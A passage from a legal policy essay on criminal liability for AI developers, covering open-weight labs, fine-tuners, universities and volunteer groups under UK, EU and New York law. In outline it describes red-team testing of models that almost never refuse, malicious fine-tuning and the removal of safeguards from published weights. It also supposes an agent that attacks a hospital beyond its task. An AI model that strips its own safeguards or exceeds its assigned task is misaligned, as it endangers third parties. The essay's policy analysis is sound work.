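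The statute would have to address the quality of evaluations, or developers would choose easy tests. OpenAI's framework is a good starting point. It calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available software, so that the result approximates what a capable attacker could achieve.

Training compute is a suitable basis for deciding which developers must test their models, as the EU thresholds showed. An agency could also designate dangerous smaller models for testing.

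**Capability as a factor in the defence.** Once harm has occurred, a jury can ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions against the dangers it knew about or would have discovered through proper tests, without deciding whether the model was "Critical". Under this approach, as under Ofcom's rule for inconclusive evidence, a developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability should prepare for the possibility that the model has it. OpenAI largely did this between 7 August and 1 September.

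This last approach should govern the main offence, with a separate duty to test for every developer above the compute threshold. Developers would know whether they had to test from the amount of compute they used, and they would test on a set schedule. Uncertainty about a model's abilities would affect only how much care was reasonable, which juries already decide. An official code of practice would answer much of the remaining complaint from some developers that they could not know in advance how much care was enough.

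### What the small developers could afford

The pre-revenue lab could pay for the tests. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated attempts to defeat Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older type of AI processor. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for the lab's training run, that is $400,000, or about 0.14% of the cost of the run. OpenAI's estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, but a lab with $2bn could afford even ten times as much.

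Monitoring would be a larger continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, so a lab that spent $50m a year running its agents would pay about $10m more to monitor them.

Developers may have more trouble finding outside testers than paying them. OpenAI used several outside organisations, some of which had worked with it on earlier launches and already knew its safeguards. A new lab with 40 staff might have to wait for testers. The law should treat a shortage of testers as a reason to postpone a release or keep agents off the internet, not as an excuse for going ahead without testing.

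The fine-tuner could not afford a comparable programme, since $400,000 is more than half its annual turnover. But it could usually rely on the open-weight lab's results, provided the lab had tested a version that almost never refused. OpenAI has a similar rule for its own models. If a model was below the High threshold, a modified version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly.

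If the open-weight lab had published no useful evaluation results, the fine-tuner could not judge how dangerous the extra answers were by comparing refusals before and after the modification. The fine-tuner should then leave the safeguards against the most serious harms in place. A public body could help many such firms by testing the most widely used open-weight models and publishing a summary of what each can do.

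## Whether open-weight developers must prevent harm by later users

Anyone who downloads the open-weight lab's model can use it to write scam emails or look for flaws in a hospital's computers, and the lab will probably never know. The lab would not be liable for this under either the bribery offence or the fraud offence. Both require a crime by an associated person, and a stranger who downloads the model performs no services for the lab. Accepting the lab's licence allows him to use the model but doesn't mean he is acting for the lab. A scammer also intends to benefit himself, whereas the fraud offence requires an intention to benefit the organisation or its clients.

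The fine-tuner, too, normally has no connection to the lab. This would change if the lab hired it to adapt the model for a customer. If the fine-tuner then lied to the customer about what the model could do, it could well be committing fraud as an associated person of the lab, and the lab is large enough to be charged with failing to prevent the fraud.

Other UK offences cover people who supply the tools for a crime, but they usually depend on what the supplier knew or believed. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. The literal wording might cover a lab that expects a handful of hackers among a million users. But under their guidance, prosecutors should recognise that many security tools have honest uses and consider, among other things, whether people widely use the tool for lawful purposes.

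Parliament has recently dealt more directly with models for creating child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers model weights. It applies to developers of any size and carries a maximum sentence of five years, but had not come into force by July 2026. A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the target as AI models "optimised" to create such images. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate images.

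Section 72 divides responsibility usefully. A fine-tuner that adapted the open-weight lab's model to make these images would be guilty, while the lab, which made a general-purpose model, normally would not. Someone who only supplied the adapted model would have a defence if they proved that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A website operator that stored it for a user would commit no offence if it did not know what the model was and removed it promptly after finding out. This division works for a model adapted to a single criminal purpose, but it helps much less with a general-purpose model whose safeguards the fine-tuner has weakened, because people still use that model mostly for lawful purposes.

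### The Fisher Review's offence for platforms

The Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences' *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026) proposes holding companies responsible for crimes by people who do not work for them. Jonathan Fisher KC, the barrister who chaired the review, completed the report seven months before the government published it on 14 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026).

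Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* describes Fisher's Recommendation 2, a new corporate offence for providers of regulated user-to-user services that fail to prevent fraud on their platforms. Fisher thinks the current fraud offence has a loophole because it doesn't cover fraud by a platform's users, even when the platform earns advertising revenue from the traffic. Banks have to reimburse many victims of payment scams, while the platforms that carried the scam adverts have so far paid nothing. The new offence would be modelled on the 2023 Act, so a platform would presumably have a defence if it had reasonable procedures.

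The recommendation takes its scope from the Online Safety Act, whose definition of a user-to-user service has no minimum size. An offence with that scope could cover a hobbyists' forum as well as Facebook. If Parliament also copied the size test from the fraud offence, the forum would be exempt. LSE, where Fisher is a senior fellow, reports that the government has promised only to "carefully consider" his 47 recommendations (LSE, 2026).

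The proposal would not cover the open-weight lab if it published the weights on its own website, because visitors there don't encounter one another's content. A public repository, where users upload models for others to download, may well be a user-to-user service, since the Online Safety Act defines content to include data of any description. But someone who downloads a model and uses it to send scam emails has not committed fraud on the repository. If they post scam adverts on a social network, the network might be liable.

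Fisher's proposal supports making a company liable for what strangers do while it controls the service they are using, because a network that carries an advert can see it, take it down and close the account. This reasoning extends easily to a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers. An open-weight developer loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, so a court would have to judge it mainly on what it did before release.

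### The chatbot amendments of 2026

The amendments that the Lords passed in March 2026 came closer to covering the release of a model. The text of one, amendment 422D, is in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). It would have made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot that produced any of the following:

- language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or tactics or targets for it;
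- content that threatens national security;
- encouragement of activity that threatens public safety.

The amendments would also have made it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or to identify a risk and not act on it before making the chatbot public. The maximum sentence was again five years. RPC explains that, for users under 18, the amendments extended to content harmful to children, such as instructions for suicide.

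None of the offences in 422D had a size limit, so a company of eight people, or one person working alone, would have been as liable as OpenAI. Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer who proposed the amendments, told the Lords that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so when a chatbot entraps a child, they have no perpetrator to pursue. She also cited a test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help a user plan a shooting.

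Her case for a new law was strong, but the main offence was badly drafted. It contained no defence of reasonable precautions and did not specify how often a chatbot had to produce the forbidden content, so one answer in ten million might have been enough. English courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly indicates otherwise, so a judge might have added that requirement. Prosecutors would then have had to prove that a company had a guilty mind, a problem that failure-to-prevent offences are meant to avoid.

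The amendment also left the open-weight lab's position unclear, because it did not specify whether a fine-tuned model was still the same chatbot that the lab had created. A fine-tuner could weaken the safeguards and supply a chatbot that helped to plan an attack, even though the lab's original version refused to produce such content.

The two lesser offences suit open-weight models better because they concern what a developer does before release. With both in force, a developer could not have avoided the duty to manage known risks by skipping the assessment. Kidron offered to work with both sides of the House to improve the drafting, and a narrower version based on these two offences would have been worth having.

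The government preferred regulation. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* lists its motion for the Commons to reject all six chatbot amendments and replace them with one of its own. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron complained that the government was offering process instead of action, and asked peers to insist on her amendments. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said the dispute was about "the most effective and enforceable way" to deal with harms that both sides recognised, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Kidron replied that his promised regulations did not cover enforcement or redress. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that peers voted by 121 to 115 against insisting. The bill became law on 29 April without the chatbot offences.

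Parliament instead enacted section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as priorities. The regulations could exempt particular kinds of service or set thresholds like those for Ofcom's categories, so they may yet include a size limit. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then.

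Even broad regulations might not cover a published model. The power to make them covers an "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content. The open-weight lab's own chatbot and another company's website running the lab's model would both qualify. But a page that only offers weights for download does not generate content, and a copy on a criminal's own computer is not an internet service.

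In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "Stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's approach. A month earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told developers that they should not release a system if they cannot adequately control the risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He was talking about frontier systems in general, but applied to open weights, his advice means that a developer has to be satisfied about the risks before it publishes.

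### Whether publication counts as deployment

The offence Slabe proposes applies to a company that developed and deployed the AI system. Slabe would define deployment to include "releasing it publicly", so publishing a model probably counts. A lab could still argue that it had released a model and not a system, because it supplied a file of numbers while the user supplied the computer, the software that runs the model and the instructions.

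A court should reject the argument that releasing a model's weights is not deployment, but a criminal statute should rule it out explicitly. The statute could define deployment to include making the weights available to anyone outside the company. Otherwise the offence might not cover a developer that gave up all control of its model, even though it would cover one that monitored every conversation on its own servers.

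The requirement to have both developed and deployed a model also leaves some people out. A company that offers an unmodified copy of a lab's model to the public has deployed it but did not develop it. A fine-tuner developed only part of its model, although that part may be what made the model dangerous. The statute could cover fine-tuners by treating anyone who modifies a model as a developer of the modified version.

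Slabe's article is less clear about how the model must be connected to the harm. His list of the offence's elements requires the system's conduct to have "caused" the harm, but he later would have the prosecution prove that the system caused or materially contributed to it. The defence refers to precautions against causing harm and against "materially assisting or encouraging" it. These differences could decide the case for the open-weight lab, though they hardly matter for a company whose own agents hack someone.

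### A user's free choice

In R v Kennedy (No 2) (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The Lords reasoned that the criminal law treats adults of sound mind as responsible for their own choices. Bosque freely and knowingly injected himself, so Kennedy had not caused the injection. Kennedy had still committed a crime by supplying the drug.

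On this reasoning, a man who asks the lab's model how to disable a hospital's computers, and then disables them, causes the damage. The lab only supplied the means. If Slabe's offence requires causation in the ordinary sense, it would not cover most deliberate misuse of published models.

A failure-to-prevent offence would still cover some cases. The rule in Kennedy applies to informed adults, so it would not necessarily protect a developer whose model had persuaded a child to hurt himself. Nor would the rule apply where the user never chose the harm, for example if he told an agent to test his own network and the agent attacked a hospital instead.

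The Lords had taken a different approach to pollution in Environment Agency v Empress Car Co (1998). A company kept a diesel tank with no lock on its tap in a yard that drained into a river, and somebody opened the tap overnight. The Lords held that the company had still caused the pollution, because such interference is an ordinary fact of life that a company storing diesel should expect. In Kennedy, the Lords explained that Empress had not laid down a general rule for criminal law. But a legislature could choose the Empress approach for AI, and people weaken the safeguards on published models often enough for a developer to expect this.

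It would be simpler for the statute to cover material assistance expressly. A person who helps with a crime can be guilty without having caused it, so the user's free choice would no longer protect the lab from liability. But the offence could become too wide, covering a lab whose model corrected a fraudster's spelling or found a bus timetable for a murderer. The statute should therefore require that the model made the harm substantially easier, quicker or more likely than the offender's other available tools would have.

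A prosecutor might also struggle to prove which model the offender used. A developer that runs its own model usually has records of the conversations, but a published model leaves records only on the user's machine, if at all. Many cases would depend on the police seizing the offender's computer.

### When the lab and the fine-tuner both contributed

The argument that the fine-tuner alone is responsible is weaker than the same argument about the user. The fine-tuner deliberately changed the model but did not choose the attack, so the rule in Kennedy does not clearly apply to its modification. English law also accepts that a harm can have more than one legal cause. A prosecutor could therefore charge both the original developer and the fine-tuner, and each would have to prove that its own precautions were reasonable.

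What each should have done depends on where the dangerous ability came from.

| How the harm arose | Question for the open-weight lab | Question for the fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| The offender used the original model | Were its tests and safeguards reasonable? | None; it was not involved |
| The model already had the ability, and the fine-tuner made it less likely to refuse | Had it tested a version that does not refuse before publishing? | Had it compared refusals before and after, and acted on the result? |
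| The fine-tuner added an ability that the original lacked | Could reasonable tests have shown how easily someone could add it? | Had it tested the new ability and restricted access? |
| The offender removed the safeguards himself | The same as in the second row | None; it was not involved |

In the second row, both the lab and the fine-tuner could be guilty. The lab released a model with a dangerous ability, knowing that others could remove the safeguard, and the fine-tuner removed it. Neither should be able to avoid liability by blaming the other. The EU's one-third rule leaves nobody responsible for assessing this danger, and an AI offence could fill that gap by giving each company a duty suited to what it knew and controlled.

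The third row is more favourable to the lab. Suppose the fine-tuner trained the model on confidential designs for attacking power stations, which the lab had never seen. The lab would normally be acquitted, because a developer can't test for everything that later users might add. But if its own tests had shown that a little extra training made the model very good at such attacks, it could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

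### Precautions before publication

Because others can modify a published model, testing only the original's normal behaviour is not enough. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). One version, which could browse the web, learned to help with biological threats. Another practised on hacking challenges.

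These versions of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss might have added a little to what other open-weight models already offered, but not much. OpenAI relied partly on these results when it decided to publish.

A court would find such a test more useful than evidence that the original model refuses harmful requests, however often it does so. However, OpenAI was testing its own product and had an incentive to get a reassuring result. The result also shows only what its staff could achieve with 2025 methods, and outsiders have had the weights ever since. The open-weight lab should have at least one outside team run the same test.

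A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the most dangerous material by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. They then trained the models further on the dangerous material to see how quickly the models would learn it.

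The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. Earlier methods, which add safeguards after the main training, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

These figures are encouraging for the open-weight lab. At the prices assumed earlier, its training run cost about $7m, so 1% of that is $70,000. The fine-tuner's 10²⁰ FLOP would train the lab's 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 million tokens, which is within the range the experiment covered.

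The result may not carry over to a model ten times the size. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave much of the specialist literature on viruses out of the training data and still have a good model for most purposes, but it can't do the same with programming. A model that is very good at finding and fixing flaws in software will also be good at finding flaws to attack.

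Some researchers have tried to train models so that later users cannot easily undo their safeguards. Qi and colleagues examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The designers of both had reported strong protection, but small changes to the test, such as reordering the training examples, could make it fail. A developer relying on such a safeguard should therefore need much better evidence than its designer's own results. A model's ordinary tendency to refuse harmful requests still discourages casual misuse, but it should count for very little against serious harms.

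The lab could stage the release, first offering the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If nothing alarming happened over about three months, it could publish the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger versions in stages over nine months. The lab loses some customers by waiting, but outside researchers get time to find problems while the lab can still fix them. A trial without incident is weak evidence about determined criminals, who may wait for the weights.

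A lab's licence can forbid criminal use, but criminals will ignore it. The licence is more useful against identifiable companies, such as one that fine-tunes the model, and it gives the lab grounds to ask a repository to remove a version that breaks its terms. The EU's open-source exemption allows proportionate safety restrictions, so the lab can include them without losing the exemption.

After release, repositories can do more than the lab because they can remove a dangerous version, label it, or limit who may download it. Section 72 protects a website host that promptly removes a forbidden model after learning of it, and this rule would be a sensible basis for an AI offence too. It would give hosts a reason to respond to warnings without making them test every uploaded file. The lab should have a named contact at each of the main repositories before it publishes, because finding one during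 an emergency could take days, and people will keep downloading the model in the meantime.

### The case for publishing

If an AI offence required developers to keep control of their models forever, nobody could lawfully publish a model, which would be a serious loss. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models spread power over AI more widely, encourage innovation, and let scientists examine how models work. O'Brien and colleagues could study filtering in detail only because they had full access to their models. A hospital can also run a published model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company.

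Open models also help small companies compete. The fine-tuner could not train a model like the lab's, so without published weights it would depend on a large lab, which could raise its prices or cut off access.

However, a developer cannot undo a mistake once it has published a model's weights. It can only ask people to stop using the model, and the users most likely to cause harm are also the most likely to refuse.

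Each side is right about some models. Most published models could do only moderate harm, and the benefits of publishing them clearly outweigh the risks. The argument for control gets stronger as the worst plausible harm gets more severe, so under the grid suggested earlier, developers would normally keep the weights private if a model could cause a catastrophe. Competition is a poor reason to publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

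### Added risk as a defence

Kapoor and colleagues also argue for measuring an open model's danger by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This is a sound principle for a court judging precautions, because keeping a model private prevents very little harm if an equally capable one without safeguards is already on thousands of computers.

But the court's choice of comparison matters. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models. A closed model with strong safeguards is a misleading comparison, because an attacker can't easily get at its most dangerous abilities. An open-weight developer could truthfully claim that its model was no more capable than a chatbot already used by millions, and still be the first to give those abilities to people the chatbot would have refused.

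The distinction matters more when open models are close behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months, averaged across many abilities. The gap for hacking may differ. A gap of a few months would leave hospitals and other potential targets little time to fix flaws that the closed models had found.

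Measuring only marginal risk also overlooks how small increases add up. Suppose one in 100 would-be attackers could succeed with existing models, and ten developers each release a model that allows one more to succeed. Each developer could claim to have added very little, but together they would have raised the number from one to 11.

A court should compare a published model only with alternatives that an attacker could actually have obtained and used without comparable safeguards. The developer should have to show that it recorded this comparison before release, since a similar model is easy to find after an accident. Low added risk should excuse a developer only from expensive precautions. If filtering costs $70,000, the developer should filter, whatever its competitors have published. Small increases in risk can add up if developers compare each model with the one released the week before.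 A regulator could deal with this by setting a baseline each year.

### Duties after release

In product liability cases, British courts mostly judge a product as of the time of supply. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, they consider what safety people were entitled to expect when the producer supplied it, and a product is not defective merely because later ones are safer. This approach is fair to open-weight developers, who can't add a safeguard in 2028 to copies that people downloaded in 2026. A jury should not convict a developer because a better method appeared in 2027.

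The main weakness of judging a developer only on its original release is that the developer has no reason to act on dangers discovered later. Suppose that 18 months after a lab publishes a model, researchers find that it is far better at attacking hospital computers than the lab's careful tests had shown. Thousands of people still download the model from the lab each week. If the law applied only to the original release, the lab could lawfully do nothing about the finding.

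Product safety rules already deal with this by requiring producers to watch for new risks, warn customers and, if necessary, recall the product. A recall would achieve little for published weights, but the lab could take several other steps within days:

- stop offering the model and ask repositories to remove it, along with modified versions that have the same ability;
- tell the government and the organisations most at risk, before describing the danger in public;
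- warn known business users, including the fine-tuner, and give them a safer version if it has one;
- test its next model for the same ability before publishing it.

The best rule is to judge the original release and the lab's later conduct separately. A court would judge the release by what reasonable tests could have shown at the time, and the later conduct by what the lab had since learned and could still do. The lab would have a good defence if an attacker downloaded the model before the lab discovered the problem, but not if he downloaded it from the lab's own page a month after the discovery.

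The continuing duty should also be light enough for a small developer. The fine-tuner can't monitor the whole internet for copies of its model, but it can publish an email address for safety reports, read them, and take its own version down. Many eight-person firms eventually close, leaving nobody to do even that, which is another reason to put most of the effort into deciding whether to publish.

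## Universities, non-profits and volunteer groups

Many open-weight models come from universities, charities and volunteers. Whether a failure-to-prevent offence applies to these developers depends first on their legal form, and only then on their size. A university is a legal person, so a prosecutor can charge it, and it may count as large because of staff and income that have nothing to do with AI. A group of volunteers may have no legal existence apart from its members. If so, the existing failure-to-prevent offences do not apply to it, and an AI offence drafted in the same way would not either, however dangerous the group's model was.

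### Which bodies can commit the offence

The UK fraud offence applies to any incorporated body that is large enough, however it was incorporated. The Home Office's guidance on the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* mentions incorporation by Royal Charter, which created many British universities, and by statute, which created NHS trusts. The offence also applies to partnerships, but not to other unincorporated bodies. Universities are clearly included, since the guidance warns them that colleges teaching their courses under contract may be associated persons.

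The Bribery Act adds the condition that the body must carry on a business. According to the Ministry of Justice, a body with charitable or educational aims meets this condition if it engages in commercial activities, whatever it does with the profits. A university that charges fees or sells consultancy would presumably be covered. A small charity that lives on donations and gives its models away could argue that it carries on no business. The condition would therefore suit an AI offence badly.

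The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* deals more fully with bodies other than companies. An organisation is guilty under the Act if gross failings in how it runs its activities cause a death. The prosecution has to prove the failings, so this is not a failure-to-prevent offence. The Act covers police forces and listed government departments, although Crown bodies are normally immune from prosecution. It also covers partnerships, trade unions and employers' associations that employ somebody. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that an unincorporated charity run by trustees is outside the offence unless its underlying structure is one of those listed, such as a partnership with employees.

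| Body | Bribery Act | Fraud offence | Corporate manslaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | If it engages in commercial activities | If large | Covered |
| Incorporated charity | If it engages in commercial activities | If large | Covered |
| Partnership | Covered | If large | If it has employees |
| Unincorporated volunteers | Outside | Outside | Outside |

With Parliament's approval, ministers can extend the 2007 Act to more kinds of unincorporated association. An AI offence could cover volunteer groups from the start by applying to any "person", because in UK statutes that word includes unincorporated bodies unless the statute shows otherwise. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers frontier models, goes further by defining a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert".

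A wider definition would not settle who pays the fine. A partnership convicted of corporate manslaughter pays from its own funds, not from its members' assets. Applying the same rule to volunteer groups would protect volunteers' homes and savings, but a group with no funds would pay nothing.

### Four makers of open models

Four real developers show how much legal form varies. The compute figures below are estimates from the formula in the EU guidelines.

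| Developer | Legal form | Model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL and ETH Zurich | Public institutions, each a legal person | Apertus (2025): 70bn parameters, 15tn tokens | 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Allen Institute for AI | US non-profit corporation | OLMo 2 (2025): 32bn parameters, 6tn tokens | 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP |
| EleutherAI, before 2023 | Unincorporated online group | GPT-NeoX (2022): 20bn parameters, about 470bn tokens | 6×10²² FLOP |
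| EleutherAI, since 2023 | US non-profit corporation | Pythia (2023): 12bn parameters, 300bn tokens | 2×10²² FLOP |
| BigScience | Unincorporated collaboration | BLOOM (2022): 176bn parameters, 366bn tokens | 3.9×10²³ FLOP |

If an AI offence used the fraud offence's rules on legal form and size, and applied to foreign bodies whose models did harm in the UK, the two Swiss universities would count as large. Each has thousands of staff and substantial assets, but few of those staff work on AI. The example university would also count as large, although perhaps only a dozen of its staff built its model.

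Because the two universities made Apertus together, a court would have to decide which of them was responsible for a particular failing. It could follow the approach in the guidance on bribery. When organisations run a joint venture by contract, without forming a company, an employee of one is not assumed to act for the others, and the court considers how much control each had. For an AI model, that would mean asking who ran the safety tests and who decided to publish it.

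The Allen Institute for AI is also a legal person, but its size is harder to classify. It relies mainly on gifts and grants, which do not count as turnover. Unless its sales were substantial, it would count as large only with both more than 250 employees and more than £18m in assets. A well-funded institute with 200 researchers could therefore fall outside the offence for the same reason as the pre-revenue lab.

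EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It released GPT-NeoX in February 2022, about a year before it set up a non-profit institute. Until the institute existed, prosecutors would have had no organisation to charge. Afterwards they would have had one, although its small staff would probably have kept it below the UK size threshold. If the offence had no size threshold, incorporating would expose a group to prosecution for the same kind of work it was already doing, which would discourage groups from incorporating. That would be unfortunate, because incorporation normally gives a group a board, accounts and a contact for reporting problems with its model.

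BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers in 2021 and 2022, never incorporated. But Hugging Face, a company, coordinated it, the French state supplied the computing through its Jean Zay supercomputer, and most of the researchers had employers. A collaboration may therefore not be a legal entity but still include several large organisations that a court could hold responsible for what they controlled.

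None of these models reached the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, let alone the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American laws. An offence that applied only above either threshold would exempt them all, even without an explicit exemption for research. That may change, because Apertus used more than 60% of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold, and a successor trained with twice as much would exceed it.

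Doctoral students do much of the work on university models, and many are not employees. Under the existing UK offences, a court would have to decide whether a student was performing services for the university or only studying there. An AI statute should instead treat a model as the university's if someone trained it in a project the university supervised, or on computers it allocated. A university can track the use of its computers, even though it can't read everything its staff and students upload. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4m at the prices assumed for the pre-revenue lab, so the manager of the computing centre would almost certainly notice it.

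### Research exemptions in the EU and New York

The EU's AI Act has two general research exemptions, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before anyone places a model on the market or puts it into service.

Publishing a model may end its protection under the research exemptions in the EU AI Act. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), Wernick and Meding point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. Uploading a model for others to download may count as placing it on the market. The main machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models with their papers, so ordinary academic practice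 could bring a model within the Act.

The best argument available to a volunteer group is that the Act covers only commercial supply. Wernick and Meding reply that commercial activity has a broad meaning in EU guidance on product law. It can include the work of a non-profit that operates in a business-like context, although occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count. A university that regularly releases models with a corporate partner is therefore more likely to be covered than a student who uploads one with a thesis.

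Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, and to allow their use only for research. They accept that this advice suits general-purpose models poorly. It could even be counterproductive for those models, because a research-only licence disqualifies the developer from the open-source exemption.

The makers of Apertus, by contrast, designed the model with the Act's transparency duties in mind. They published it under a licence that allows commercial use, and the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to customers. This suggests that a large university can meet the basic duties, but it is not good evidence about a small research group, which may have neither lawyers nor a computing centre.

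An AI offence should not copy Article 2(8), because that would protect internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A university could also fail to seal its test environment, and the victim would be harmed just as much if the test was for a journal article.

New York's exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models, so it may not cover a business that a university runs using the results. It also covers the Empire AI consortium, a computing project shared by New York universities, whether or not the consortium is doing research. The exemption does not cover universities outside the state or independent institutes such as the Allen Institute.

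The exemption corrects an odd effect of the Act's revenue threshold. If the example university trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, its £800m income, which includes tuition fees, would make it a large frontier developer with more duties than the pre-revenue lab, which would have only the basic ones.

If a university exempt from the RAISE Act trained a frontier model and sold it, the buyer could run it for years without any duties under the Act. An earlier version of the Act treated a company that acquired all the rights to a model as its developer. The amended version applies only to those who train models, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that merely deploy or host other people's models are not frontier developers. An AI offence should make the buyer answerable for how it uses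 the model, and the university for any tests it skipped before the sale.

### Who else could answer for a volunteer group's model

Suppose the volunteer group's model helps someone disable a hospital's computers. If the group can't be charged, a prosecutor might consider charging the people who built the model, the website that hosts it, and whoever funded it.

English law sometimes holds members responsible for an unincorporated group's offence. In R v L and F (2008), oil leaked into a watercourse from the tank of a golf club, an unincorporated association with about 900 members. Prosecutors charged the club's chairman and treasurer. The Court of Appeal held that prosecutors could charge the club or individual members, because in law the members jointly kept the tank.

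Applied to AI, that reasoning could expose a volunteer who had only corrected the spelling in the instructions. It would also remove one of the Law Commission's reasons for accepting a reversed burden of proof, which is that nobody goes to prison. The 2007 Act has a better rule. Nobody can be guilty of assisting corporate manslaughter, but prosecutors can charge an individual separately with gross negligence manslaughter, which they have to prove in full. An AI offence should follow that rule and leave individual volunteers to the ordinary criminal law.

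A repository that hosts a model usually had no part in training or testing it. Under the EU guidelines, uploading a model to a repository doesn't make the repository its provider (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). The host should be liable only if it ignores a credible warning. If it also coordinated the project, as Hugging Face did for BLOOM, it should answer for that role as well.

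A foundation that gives a grant for language research may know very little about the resulting model. Making it liable for every harm the model causes would discourage grants without making models much safer. But a funder can make payment conditional on safety tests. A funder that chose the training data or insisted on early publication would be closer to a developer, and a court should treat it as one.

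Donors of compute are better placed than other funders to prevent harm, because they know roughly how much computing the group uses and can stop the run. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the processors for GPT-NeoX. The example group's 3×10²³ FLOP would be worth about $420,000 at the assumed prices, and somebody at the donor has to approve a gift of that size.

Someone who donates compute to a volunteer group doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do, so it would be unfair to make them liable for all its harms. It would be enough to require donors, before supplying compute above a set amount, to obtain the name of an incorporated body that accepts responsibility for the model. The volunteers could form a non-profit, or ask a university or an established charity to act for them. That body would need real control over testing and publication. Otherwise, it could be prosecuted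 for failing to prevent harms it had no power to prevent.

This arrangement would not cover a group that pooled its members' own computers. It would also burden volunteers whose models are harmless, so the set amount should be well above what hobbyists normally use. If a group avoided the arrangement, the statute could treat the group itself as a defendant and let a court order whoever controlled its accounts to stop distributing the model.

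### Whether to exempt research bodies

Research models benefit the public in ways their makers can't charge for. Outsiders can study Apertus, OLMo and Pythia in unusual detail because their makers published far more than the weights. Safety research sometimes requires a dangerous model, for instance to test whether a safeguard survives further training. A university that feared prosecution might leave such work to companies, which have less reason to publish unwelcome results.

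Wernick and Meding argue that public research institutions have limited legal and administrative capacity to comply and should get the same support as SMEs. Their argument is persuasive for help with forms and fees. But if an institution as large as the example university lacks AI safety experts, that is partly its own choice.

The main argument against an exemption is that a model can do the same damage to a hospital whoever trained it. The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies, objected to New York's university exemption because the exemption did not address the dangers of models made by academics. The Alliance also warned that companies might end collaborations with New York universities to avoid an uneven burden. Its members had an interest in weakening the bill, but its point about danger is correct.

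An exemption would also tempt companies to move risky work into non-profits. Even without bad motives, the boundary between non-profit and commercial work can blur. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Stability AI, another company, supplied the computing power and then sold access to the model.

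Under EU copyright law, a research organisation loses the research exception, which lets it copy protected material, if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. In 2024 a Hamburg court allowed LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the data for Stable Diffusion, to rely on this exception against a photographer. LAION had made its dataset available to everyone, and the photographer had not shown that any company had both decisive influence and preferential access.

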